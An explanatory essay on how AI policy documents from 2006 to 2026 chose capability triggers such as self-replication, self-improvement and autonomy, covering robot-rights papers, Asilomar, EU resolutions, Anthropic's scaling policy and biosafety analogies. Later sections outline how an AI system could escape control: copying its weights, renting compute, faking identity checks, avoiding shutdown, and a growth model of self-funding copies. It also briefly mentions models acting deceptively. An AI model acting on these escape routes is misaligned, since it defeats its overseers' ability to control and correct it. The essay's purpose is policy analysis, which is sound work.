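# How policy documents chose the AI capabilities that trigger new obligations, 2006–2026

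## What a capability trigger is and what kinds of obligation follow

A capability trigger is a stated condition about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do; once a system meets it, a new obligation takes effect. Triggers let governments and companies decide in advance what someone must do if a more capable system appears, without placing new obligations on present systems. Since 2006, many such conditions have appeared in government forecasts, ethics guidelines, company policies and laws, and a few abilities recur: copying oneself, improving oneself, and acting for long periods without human direction.

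The obligations have changed more than the abilities that trigger them. In 2006 the consultancy Outsights and the polling firm Ipsos MORI suggested, in a short paper for the British government, that robots able to "reproduce and improve themselves" might prompt calls for robots to have human rights, according to Network Computing's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* (2006). Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, adopted a policy under which early signs of self-copying in a model would oblige the company to guard that model against theft and to control its use more tightly. Both documents concern roughly the same kind of machine, but the first was about what society might come to owe the machine, and the second was about the maker's duty to protect society from it.

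### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the structure for newcomers. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay training or release if they are not ready. This formula omits the step of finding out whether the model has capability X, so a working trigger needs three parts: a condition, a test of whether a system meets it, and a duty that follows.

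In Karnofsky's example, the trigger is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. He suggests a chance of success above 10 percent for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer must then release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such coaching, and store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model, or even keep it.

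Testing is the hard part, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which one group of novices would try to build the weapon with the model's help and another group would try without it. Testers use substitutes instead. They can have volunteers work with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel to learn where advice matters most. Most often they ask the model chemistry and biology questions. The results are informative mainly when the model does badly, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser.

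For that reason Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed pairing each trigger with the hardest test that anyone could run in principle. He conceded that even a model that passed might lack the dangerous ability, because success in a controlled setting is not the same as raising risk in the world. But no practical test could then settle the matter, so he argued that developers should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

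Operationalizing a capability means turning its description into a test or rule of this kind. Anthropic's 2023 trigger for self-copying shows how many choices that takes. The condition was "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". The test was a set of computer tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. One sample task was to write a simple worm that would carry an AI agent onto poorly secured machines. Another, only distantly related to escaping human control, was to add an administration page to Flask, a common web-programming toolkit. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders for simpler precursors of replication, so a pass would have been a warning sign rather than proof of the ability.

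Karnofsky argues that if a quick, inexpensive measure removes a risk, developers should adopt it as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, without waiting for a trigger. He would reserve triggers for measures that are expensive or take years to prepare, and for threats with a credible threat model (a step-by-step account of how the capability leads to harm) and a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage. Triggers also let people who expect dangerous AI within a year and people who never expect it sign the same commitment, since the sceptics believe it will require little of them beyond the testing. As the Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges, triggers suit some risks poorly, because harm that builds up through many small incidents offers no single moment to prepare for.

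Conditions other than capabilities can also trigger obligations. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described a proposal by a group of prominent researchers to decide in advance which policy responses would follow from various conditions, including demonstrated harms. Lawmakers may also choose a proxy trigger, a stand-in for capability such as the computing power used to train a model or the developer's revenue. Proxies are easier to check than capabilities but are weaker evidence of danger.

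### The biosafety comparison

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have long worked under rules with this structure. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) describes the older version of the system, in which specialists placed each organism in one of four risk groups, and the group determined the laboratory's biosafety level. The condition was the organism's group, the test was to look it up, and the duty was to follow a set of rules on practices, equipment and building design. Florida State University's *BSL-4* guidance lists the Marburg and Congo-Crimean hemorrhagic fever viruses as agents for Level 4, the highest level.

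Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic put its own 2023 models at Level 2 and wrote out the conditions and safeguards for Level 3. It noted that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher AI levels describe systems that nobody has built. AI developers therefore have to describe a hazard before seeing an example of it, without the evidence from actual infections that biosafety officers can consult. For that reason, Anthropic left Level 4 almost blank and promised to define it before training any Level 3 model. It expected further levels above Level 4, whereas the biosafety scale has a known top level.

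Biosafety specialists were themselves moving away from the fixed ladder, which further complicates the comparison. The World Health Organization's 2004 manual still relied largely on risk groups, but in the 2020 edition the WHO cut the automatic link and told laboratories to assess the work they actually do. A technician who handles tuberculosis bacteria in a sealed culture faces much less exposure than one who breaks up a concentrated pellet of the same bacteria with ultrasound. Cena-Diez, who is promoting a replacement scheme and so has some stake, argues that the rigid link wastes resources on some work and leaves staff under-protected in other work. In the foreword to the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, US officials likewise call risk assessment the manual's core principle and stress that the manual is advice, not regulation.

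Anthropic later made a comparable change for a different reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific lists of controls for future levels of capability had proved "overly rigid", and that the company now prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make about risk. Biologists had dropped the automatic link because they knew a great deal about how procedures vary, but Anthropic knew too little about future systems to keep its fixed lists.

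### Four kinds of obligation

The "then" half of a trigger can place duties on different parties, and much confusion in this field comes from treating these duties as the same.

| Kind of obligation | Who bears it | Example | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty owed to the machine | The state | Housing or income support for robots | Courts, if a legislature first grants the right |
| Duty of the machine | The machine | Paying tax, military service | The state |
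| Duty a developer takes on itself | The developer | Pausing training until security is ready | The developer's own board; outsiders only through criticism |
| Duty imposed by law | Usually the developer | Publishing a plan for catastrophic risk | Regulators and courts |

The British paper of 2006 discussed rights for robots and the civic duties that would balance them. The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate* quoted its list of benefits, which included "robo-healthcare" for repairs. None of this required engineers or manufacturers to do anything. The roboticist Winfield (2007), in *The Rights of Robot*, pointed out that it was not even clear whether humans or the robots themselves would call for the rights. A legal commentator in SCL's *Autonomous Robots and the Law* objected that the paper discussed pensions for robots when the pressing issue was which humans would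 be responsible, under civil or criminal law, for what autonomous machines did.

Company policies place obligations on a human organisation that can also rewrite them. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. The same policy let the board amend the commitment after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. By February 2026, Anthropic was separating the measures it would take regardless of competitors from more ambitious ones that it recommended to the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone (Anthropic, 2026).

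Law is supposed to remove that freedom. So far it has done so only in part, because it requires developers to have a framework but lets them draft it. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as measures that require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws.

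One capability can trigger several of these duties together, but the duties can conflict. Anthropic's 2023 policy provided that if a model overshot the next safety level during training, executives would meet immediately to decide whether the danger justified deleting its weights. Deletion would presumably conflict with any rights a legislature had granted the model.

### Copying, improving and acting alone

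Self-replication means making a working copy of oneself somewhere else. An ordinary computer worm does this by following a fixed script, without learning or pursuing any plan beyond spreading. AI developers worry about a broader ability called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which an AI system copies itself, obtains money or computing power, adapts to obstacles and keeps running without human help. Anthropic assigned early signs of replication in the laboratory to Level 3, and guessed that Level 4 would involve a model able to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely.

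Self-improvement means that a system makes itself, or its successor, better at what it does. A chess program that learns by playing against itself does this in a narrow way, though it does not copy itself or act outside the game. Recursive self-improvement is a stronger form, in which each improvement speeds up the next. The chess program lacks this because playing better chess does not help it design a better way of learning. Recent policies mostly approach recursive self-improvement through AI research automation, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers and engineers, because companies can try to measure that.

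Autonomy is the ability to carry out long sequences of actions toward a goal without human direction. A programming agent that works through a list of bugs overnight has considerable autonomy, but it does not copy itself or change its own weights.

In practice the three overlap, and policy writers often group them all under autonomy. An AI system would need considerable autonomy to copy itself onto machines whose owners were defending them. Research automation depends less on autonomy, since a model could greatly speed up AI research with a person operating it throughout, and Karnofsky words his trigger to cover acceleration "by any mechanism". His list of six candidate triggers includes research automation but has no separate entry for replication, which Anthropic had made a separate trigger a year earlier.

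### Misses, false alarms and the evidence

A miss is a serious risk that no trigger caught. It can happen because nobody wrote a trigger for that risk, because the writers set the threshold too high, or because the test failed to reveal an ability the model had. Anthropic's example of the last cause is a model trained to refuse harmful requests, which may decline a test task it could perform. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability.

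A false alarm occurs when a model meets a trigger without posing the risk the trigger was meant to indicate. The model may pass a test because it has memorised similar problems, or it may have the ability but still pose little danger. According to the change log in Anthropic's policy, the company concluded in October 2024 that replication ability at the levels it had first considered would not call for Level 3 safeguards. This in effect identified a false alarm before it occurred.

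Developers can reduce the risk of a late warning by accepting more false alarms. In 2023 Anthropic set its tests to go off early. It aimed for a sixfold margin in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power, and planned to test again at every fourfold increase. An early signal is not a false alarm if the danger is close, but under the 2023 policy Anthropic itself judged how close it was. If a test went off before safeguards were ready, the company would pause, analyse whether the test had been too cautious, and if so write a new one and carry on. This procedure is reasonable enough, but it leaves the decision to the company that would lose most from a pause.

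A trigger's condition can also be met without anything changing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to halt AI development if models showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, and that no halt followed. The commitment is hypothetical, so nobody broke a promise, but the example shows how easily people can change a threshold they never wrote down.

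The triggers of the past twenty years raise three questions: why they shifted, whether anyone could put them into practice, and whether they tracked real risk. Each question requires different evidence.

The main evidence for the reasons behind the shifts is the documents and their writers' explanations, which can lack detail. Karnofsky observed in December 2024 that companies had published their triggers without describing how they arrived at them, although sixteen companies had by then promised to set thresholds and explain how they chose them. A stated reason may also not be the real one, particularly where a change makes compliance easier. The theory of why these capabilities might be dangerous offers a partial check, because it can be used to test whether a stated reason makes sense.

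The most direct evidence on whether capability triggers can be applied in practice comes from controlled tests and developers' own threshold decisions. Tests show what testers can measure, and the decisions show whether those measurements were conclusive when a release depended on them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. It said some models were clearly near a threshold, but it had no conclusive way to tell whether they had passed it.

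The hardest of the three questions is whether triggers tracked risk. Theory can make a danger plausible but cannot show how likely it is, and laboratory tests measure ability, not harm. Incidents outside the laboratory can show that the triggers missed a risk, if serious harm came from an ability that no trigger named or from a model below every threshold. An absence of incidents is much harder to interpret. The catastrophes Anthropic had in mind in 2023, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, might well be rare even if every trigger were badly chosen. And where a developer has put safeguards in place, nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

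## Foresight reports and ethics guidelines, 2006–2019

### Rights for robots

"Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?" came out of a long-range planning exercise. According to *Horizons*, an Ipsos MORI brochure, the British government's new Horizon Scanning Centre engaged Outsights and Ipsos MORI in March 2005 to help policymakers prepare for the next 50 years. The result was the Sigma Scan, 146 short papers on issues across all of public policy. The government released it in December 2006 with the Delta Scan, 100 papers on science and technology. Both were foresight reports, which explore possible futures but are not binding.

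The robo-rights paper predicted calls for robot rights if AI existed and was widely used, or if robots could reproduce and improve themselves. Duties would arise only if governments gave in to those calls. States would then owe robots benefits such as housing, and robots would vote, pay taxes and perhaps serve in the military. Davoudi's (2006) summary for the Financial Times, *UK report says robots will have rights*, adds the paper's forecast that output and prosperity would rise if governments managed the change correctly, with some harm to the environment from energy use and waste.

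The condition changed even within this short text. The paper's conclusion, which the law blog TechnoLlama quoted in *attack of the killer robots*, did not mention replication. The writers instead expected calls for rights as robots grew more sophisticated, and a more intense debate if AI became good enough to deploy widely.

The evidence behind the paper was thin. Winfield, who read the original, said it was a little over 700 words long and had a single link, to the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. The paper rated the prospect one star out of three and placed it 21 to 50 or more years away. The Sigma Scan team's website, as reproduced in CEI's *Scenario planning writ large in the UK*, promised a "quality assured synthesis" of leading horizon-scanning sources and listed academic publications alongside blogs and futurists. According to The Register, Richard O'Brien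 of Outsights similarly said the team had started from authoritative evidence on existing trends, then added other material, including journals, interviews and blogs. Neither account explains where the replication condition came from.

*The Rights of Robots*, a 1988 paper by McNally and Inayatullah for the Hawaii courts' futures programme, may have been a source for the 2006 paper. It mentions belief systems that treat the human brain "as only a special type of computer", and the 2006 paper contains almost the same phrase. McNally and Inayatullah also expected robots to have rights within 25 to 50 years. The resemblance does not prove borrowing, but the older paper shows why replication might belong in an argument about rights. It quotes at length from the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig, who argued that AI machines would count as alive by most definitions and listed self-reproduction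 among the reasons. On that view, the ability to copy oneself was a sign of life, and being alive was a possible ground for rights.

British roboticists disliked the 2006 paper. Winfield, who headed the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, thought the chance of robot rights within 20 to 50 years was negligible, because robots then were about as intelligent as insects. *Rights for robots?* (2007), an electronics blog post, reported a talk in which he called the idea absurd "not in principle but in the 20 to 25 year timeframe mentioned". He said computers already had plenty of processing power, but nobody understood the architecture of intelligence. Before a public debate in London that April, Owen Holland of the University of Essex called the paper "poorly informed, poorly supported by science" and sensationalist, according to BBC News' *Robot future poses hard questions* (2007).

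The government had defended the scans before most of this criticism appeared. The chief scientific adviser, David King, said that "we're not in the business of predicting the future" and that officials needed to explore the widest range of possibilities. He also stressed that the scans were independent and not government policy, as Science|Business' *UK government scans the science and technology horizons* (2007) reported. This is a fair answer to Winfield's point about likelihood, since the writers had given the prospect one star, but not to Holland's call for an informed debate about "the right issues". Even a wide-ranging scan involves choosing which issues to discuss, and this one included housing for robots. In the BBC story, Winfield asked who would be at fault if an autonomous robot killed someone, and two later documents offered answers.

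### Responsibility stays with people

The first came from a meeting at a hotel in the New Forest in September 2010. *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (Winfield, 2010), written during the meeting, describes about 25 participants: a core of robotics and AI researchers, and others from fields such as law, psychology, philosophy and art history. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, organised the meeting after an EPSRC panel discussed robot ethics in 2009. The group's five rules appeared online in 2011 and later in a journal, in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017).

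The drafters began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself. They rejected these laws as a model because real laws have to address the people who design and use robots, not the robots themselves. Their second rule states that "humans, not robots, are responsible agents". The fifth requires that it be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. For this they suggested a register like the one Britain keeps for cars, or an online licence naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired the machine. A designer and a user could share liability if a design fault and the user's modification together caused the damage.

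These rules contain no capability trigger. They apply equally to a toy and a hospital robot, and people remain responsible for a robot that can learn, although its designers may have to think further ahead. With no threshold to detect, nobody has to decide whether a robot is intelligent before looking up who is responsible for it. The drawback is that the duties do not increase with the danger. A robot that could copy itself would have to meet the same general requirement of safe and secure design as a household appliance.

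The drafters also left little room for robots to make the kind of claims described in the 2006 paper. Their fourth rule forbids designers to exploit vulnerable users with an illusion of emotions, and the commentary gives the example of a manufacturer who tries to sell more to a robot companion's owner by claiming that the robot has needs. Under this rule, a robot that asked for housing might well have counted as a deceptive product.

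Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that participants at a 2016 review workshop in Sheffield voted on fourteen proposed changes to the EPSRC principles and adopted nine. The participants agreed unanimously that the principles should be amended through a thorough and inclusive process, but they argued hotly over whether a robot could ever be more than a machine. In *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), Szollosy concluded that the original group had failed to produce lasting principles because it had started from an inadequate understanding of what it means to be human. The British Standards Institution did incorporate the principles into its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots.

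### Electronic persons

The European Parliament reopened the question of legal status in February 2017 with *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to propose legislation. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had set up a working group in 2015, and the committee's rapporteur, Delvaux, had produced a draft of the resolution, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016).

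The Parliament started from existing liability law, which makes a person liable for a robot's harmful act if the act can be traced to that person and they could have foreseen and avoided it. More autonomous robots are less like simple tools in someone's hands, and robots that learn from their own experience will behave in ways that nobody foresaw. The Parliament concluded that the ordinary rules might then fail to identify who should compensate the victim.

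The resolution kept responsibility with humans for the time being. For the long run, paragraph 59(f) asked the Commission to consider a special legal status under which "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" would become electronic persons, responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament wanted this status mainly to help injured people, whereas in the 2006 paper the main beneficiary of legal status was the robot itself.

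Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, organised an open letter against the plan and called for signatures in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018). More than 150 experts warned that the plan was "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018). The letter had 257 signatories by June. The experts accused the Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how they learn, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

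The signatories denied that autonomous robots would make it impossible to hold people liable, and argued that no existing model of legal personality fitted robots. If lawmakers treated a robot like a natural person, it might acquire rights, which the signatories thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. Lawyers at a seminar in Utrecht added that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in what robots do, and that the EU might lack the power to create a legal status for robots. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) reports on the seminar, and its writer signed the letter afterwards.

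The critics had the stronger argument, partly because the Parliament acknowledged in its own resolution that manufacturers, owners or users could be held strictly liable, without proof of fault. A victim could then sue the owner even if nobody could have foreseen what the robot did, so unpredictability alone does not make an electronic person necessary. A robot would also have no money to pay damages unless people supplied it. The Parliament may have been right that cases with many contributors would be difficult, but the difficulty lies in dividing the cost among humans. In a 2020 resolution on civil liability, the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

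### Strict safety and control

In January 2017, a few weeks before the Parliament's vote, researchers and executives met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on 23 principles, which attached a very different duty to advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the meeting and set out the principles in the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants, including Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

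Under Asilomar Principle 22, AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The 2006 paper had named nearly the same two abilities, but the Asilomar principles treated them as dangers, because people might be unable to correct runaway growth. The legal status of AI remained only as a research topic, in a list of questions that Principle 2 recommended for funding.

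Unlike a trigger that depends on demonstrated ability, Principle 22 applies from the design stage, so precautions can begin before a system does anything dangerous. But it covers only systems designed for self-replication or recursive self-improvement. Its literal text would not cover a general model that learned to copy itself as a by-product of training, a case for which Anthropic's 2023 policy included tests. The principle also doesn't specify who must take the measures or how strict they should be.

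The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the list of principles was drawn up. Staff collected proposals from existing reports, condensed them, and surveyed the attendees before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added several, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed participants a final time on each version and kept those that at least 90 percent supported.

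This account describes the procedure but gives no argument for Principle 22, and the accompanying comments from signatories are about other principles. The comments do show that signatories could agree on a text while disagreeing about the danger. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle against assuming upper limits on AI capabilities, but disliked its suggestion that superhuman AI might arrive very soon and worried more about lost jobs. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported the same principle because computer security researchers routinely prepare for the worst case. The 90 percent rule probably also favoured general wording, since people like Weld and Yampolskiy could have disagreed about a numerical definition of "rapidly".

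Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to the whole procedure as self-regulation by experts. They compare it with a 1975 meeting at the same site, where 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists discussed how to resume research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) after a voluntary moratorium. They argue that this model lets the people who develop a technology set the terms of public debate, and that the 2017 version restricted public engagement, strengthened industry's control over AI governance, and promoted longtermism, a movement focused on protecting people in the distant future. They add that organisers of the 1975 meeting met again in 2000 with ethicists, historians and officials, and that this group judged the original model out of date, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong.

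There are reasonable arguments for invitation-only meetings. The 1975 meeting led to better laboratory safety, and Paul Berg, the biochemist who organised it, attributed its success to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. The Future of Life Institute defends such meetings by saying they improve common understanding among experts from industry and academia. A more public process might also have missed self-copying and self-redesign altogether. The Parliament, an elected body, included neither in its resolution's list of features for advanced robots.

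Berg's explanation, however, does not fit Principle 22 well. The biologists of 1975 knew which experiments they wanted to run and could specify physical and biological barriers, which became conditions of US government funding the following year. The Asilomar AI group named a hazard but did not describe any barriers. The charge of self-regulation therefore slightly overstates what this principle could do, because neither a company nor its critics could have shown whether the company was complying.

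Later endorsements of the Asilomar AI Principles did not supply the missing test or enforcement. A California legislative resolution introduced in 2023 only reproduced all 23 principles and declared support for them as "guiding values", according to the text of *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group's draft *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published for consultation in December 2018, listed general AI that recursively improves itself without supervision as an example of a longer-term concern, along with artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents. The members acknowledged that they had not agreed on this passage and asked the public for comments. Self-improvement was later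 dropped from the guidelines.

The final guidelines of April 2019 kept a short passage on longer-term concerns but moved the examples to a footnote. The footnote mentions general AI, consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence, but not recursive self-improvement, and notes that many people consider such concerns unrealistic. Both versions suggested keeping the subject under review. The group also wrote a detailed assessment list for developers, but its questions cover issues such as privacy, bias and human oversight in the AI systems of the time.

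### Could anyone have applied these triggers?

| Text | Trigger | Duty | Duty-holder | Test offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-rights paper (2006) | AI achieved and widely deployed, or robots that reproduce and improve themselves | If calls for rights succeed: social benefits for robots; voting, tax and military service by robots | The state, and robots in return | None |
| Principles of Robotics (2010) | None; the rules cover every robot | Safe, lawful and transparent design; a traceable responsible person | Designers, makers, owners and users | None needed; a register would identify the responsible person |
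| European Parliament resolution (2017) | The "most sophisticated autonomous robots" | Making good the damage they cause | The robot, as an electronic person | A list of features for "smart robots", but no measure of sophistication |
| Asilomar Principle 22 (2017) | AI designed to self-improve recursively or self-replicate, with possible rapid growth | Strict safety and control measures | Not stated | None |
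| EU expert group, draft (2018) | Longer-term concerns, including unsupervised recursive self-improvement | Keeping the concerns under review | Not stated | None |
| EU expert group, final (2019) | Longer-term concerns, without self-improvement as an example | Regular assessment | Not stated | None |

A usable test would let two people who disagree about AI examine the same machine and reach the same answer. None of these texts offered such a test for its triggers, with the partial exception of the Parliament's resolution.

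The Parliament asked the Commission to define smart robots by five features. A smart robot had to gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, and analyse those data. It also had to have at least a minimal physical body, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, and not be biologically alive. The fifth feature, learning from experience, was optional. Two inspectors could probably agree on whether a machine had most of these features, but the list does not separate advanced machines from ordinary ones. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and steers around furniture seems to qualify, while a far more capable AI program with no body of its own might not.

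The resolution's definition of autonomy could cover almost every machine or none, depending on which half of it an inspector stressed. It requires a robot to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". RENFORCE Blog observes that even the Game of Life, a simple program in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, could count as taking decisions. It also asks how a robot can be free of external influence if somebody had to build it. The Parliament seems to have recognised that more work was needed, because it also asked the Commission to establish criteria for deciding which robots owners would have to register.

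The 2006 condition works less well when applied to an actual machine. A Cornell University team demonstrated a self-replicating robot in 2005, as SCL noted in its discussion of robots and the law. The robot was a small stack of identical cubes that could assemble a copy of itself when people supplied more cubes. On a literal reading, half of the second condition had arguably been met a year before the paper appeared. Nobody considered the robot a candidate for citizenship, so a trigger based on such limited replication would have produced a false alarm.

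Principle 22 would have caused similar arguments. By 2017, researchers were using machine learning to design parts of other machine-learning systems. This could count as early recursive self-improvement or as ordinary engineering, depending on how much each round speeds up the next, and the principle sets no threshold for that speedup.

It would be unfair to fault every text for its missing tests. King had explicitly disclaimed prediction, and the Asilomar participants were writing principles. The criticism applies more to anyone who later cited these texts as if they had settled when a duty begins. The Principles of Robotics avoided the problem by assigning duties that did not depend on a machine's capabilities, but it therefore gave no guidance on when a more capable machine should face stricter rules.

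### What became of duties to machines

Replication was an unusual basis for rights even in 2006. When Davoudi asked about the paper, the roboticist Henrik Christensen said that conscious robots would want rights "and they probably should". *The Legal Rights of Robots*, a 1985 essay, proposed personhood for a self-aware robot that could speak English and recognise moral alternatives. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, which the 2006 paper linked to, also advocated for self-aware machines. A later group, People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, used the capacity to suffer as its criterion.

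If a duty to a machine is a duty to avoid harming someone, it depends on whether there is anyone to harm. An ability to reproduce provides very little evidence about that. Nobody thinks we owe bacteria housing because they copy themselves, and people who cannot have children lose no rights. Self-improvement is only slightly more informative, since a program could make itself faster without experiencing anything.

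Legislatures can also grant legal personhood for practical reasons, as they do for companies. Zevenbergen and co-authors (2018) proposed five necessary conditions for AI personhood: technological, economic, legal, moral and social. They judged that none had been fully met and that this was unlikely to change soon. Agreement on criteria may also have come slowly because the field was scattered. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) found that researchers often seemed unaware of colleagues with overlapping interests.

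More recent work has tried to identify signs of consciousness that researchers can look for. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) draws a list of indicator properties from scientific theories of consciousness. One example is a global workspace, in which specialised processes share information through a common channel of limited capacity. The paper compares existing AI systems with the list and finds no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the indicators. The method is more precise than anything in the 2006 paper, but it still depends on theories that scientists dispute and on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness.

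In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues added a second possible route to moral status, robust agency, which is the ability to set and pursue goals in a sophisticated way, for example by planning or reflecting on one's own aims. They argued that moral status in AI systems was a realistic enough possibility for companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. They did not claim that any present system has moral status. Their proposal places the first duties on developers, rather than on the state as the 2006 paper did, and those duties begin before anyone knows whether the system can be wronged.

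## The theory behind self-replication, self-improvement and autonomy as dangers

Self-replication and self-improvement matter for safety because each can build on its own results, though they reveal little about whether a machine can be wronged. Copies can make more copies, and better AI can help build better AI. Such a process may start too small to notice and then grow faster than people can respond. Autonomy does not grow in this way, but it removes people who might notice the problem.

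### Machines that copy themselves

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine seemed to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this by using one description in two ways. A constructor follows it as instructions to build a new machine, and then a copying device duplicates it without interpreting it and places the duplicate inside the new machine. He also suggested that machines below some level of complexity, which he did not specify, could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines as complex as themselves or more so.

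Simple self-replication turned out to be fairly easy. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) dates the first mechanical examples to the 1950s and the first self-replicating software to the 1960s. The worry about self-replication came from nanotechnology, where some researchers expected engineers to build molecular machines that could make almost anything. They feared that such a machine might copy itself in the open, using living things as raw material.

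The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, held a workshop on this problem in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The 2000 version of the resulting guidelines states that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". To prevent this, the guidelines suggest making a device depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They also suggest programming in a termination date, or encrypting the device's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it and prevent evolution.

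*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defined the hazard more narrowly. It counted a device as an autonomous replicator only if it contained the machinery to build a device like itself, the instructions for doing so, and a means of interpreting them. This is close to von Neumann's design. Jacobstein argued that nanotechnology factories would not need such devices, and that the main risks lay in what people chose to manufacture. He still worried that determined terrorists could build a replicator.

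That version appeared in April 2006, eight months before the British government released its paper on rights for robots. The idea that designers must control replicating machines therefore came earlier and from a different field. The later move from rights to safeguards was partly a return to this engineering tradition.

The nanotechnology safeguards do not transfer easily to AI. A model's weights correspond to von Neumann's description, and copying a file is easy. Computers powerful enough to run the copy are scarcer, but anyone with money can rent one. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an escaping system would have to obtain weights, obtain resources, set up working copies on other machines, and persist there. Obtaining resources could include opening a cloud computing account or fooling an identity check with a fabricated photograph.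 Identity checks and hosting bills are the nearest equivalent to an artificial vitamin, but human customers routinely pass such checks and pay such bills.

### When copies multiply

A population of AI copies that pay for their own computing can grow only if each copy earns more than it costs to run and the copies reproduce faster than people shut them down. Suppose each copy earns *y* dollars a day, costs *c* dollars a day to run, and spends its whole surplus on new copies, which cost *k* dollars each to set up. Each copy then produces (*y* − *c*)/*k* new ones per day. If people shut down a fraction *d* of the copies each day, the population grows only when (*y* − *c*)/*k* exceeds *d*.

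The table works through two cases with invented figures. Only the shutdown rate differs.

| | Growing population | Shrinking population |
|---|---|---|
| Daily income per copy | $60 | $60 |
| Daily running cost per copy | $50 | $50 |
| Cost of setting up a new copy | $200 | $200 |
| New copies per day | 5% of the population | 5% of the population |
| Copies shut down per day | 2% of the population | 8% of the population |
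| Net daily change | +3% | −3% |
| Copies after 90 days, starting from 100 | About 1,430 | About 6 |

In the growing case, an average copy survives for 50 days and produces 2.5 successors. In the shrinking case, it survives for 12.5 days and produces 0.6, so the population dies out even though every copy makes a profit. Defenders can therefore shrink the population without finding all the copies at once, as long as they keep the average lifetime below 20 days, the time a copy needs to pay for a replacement.

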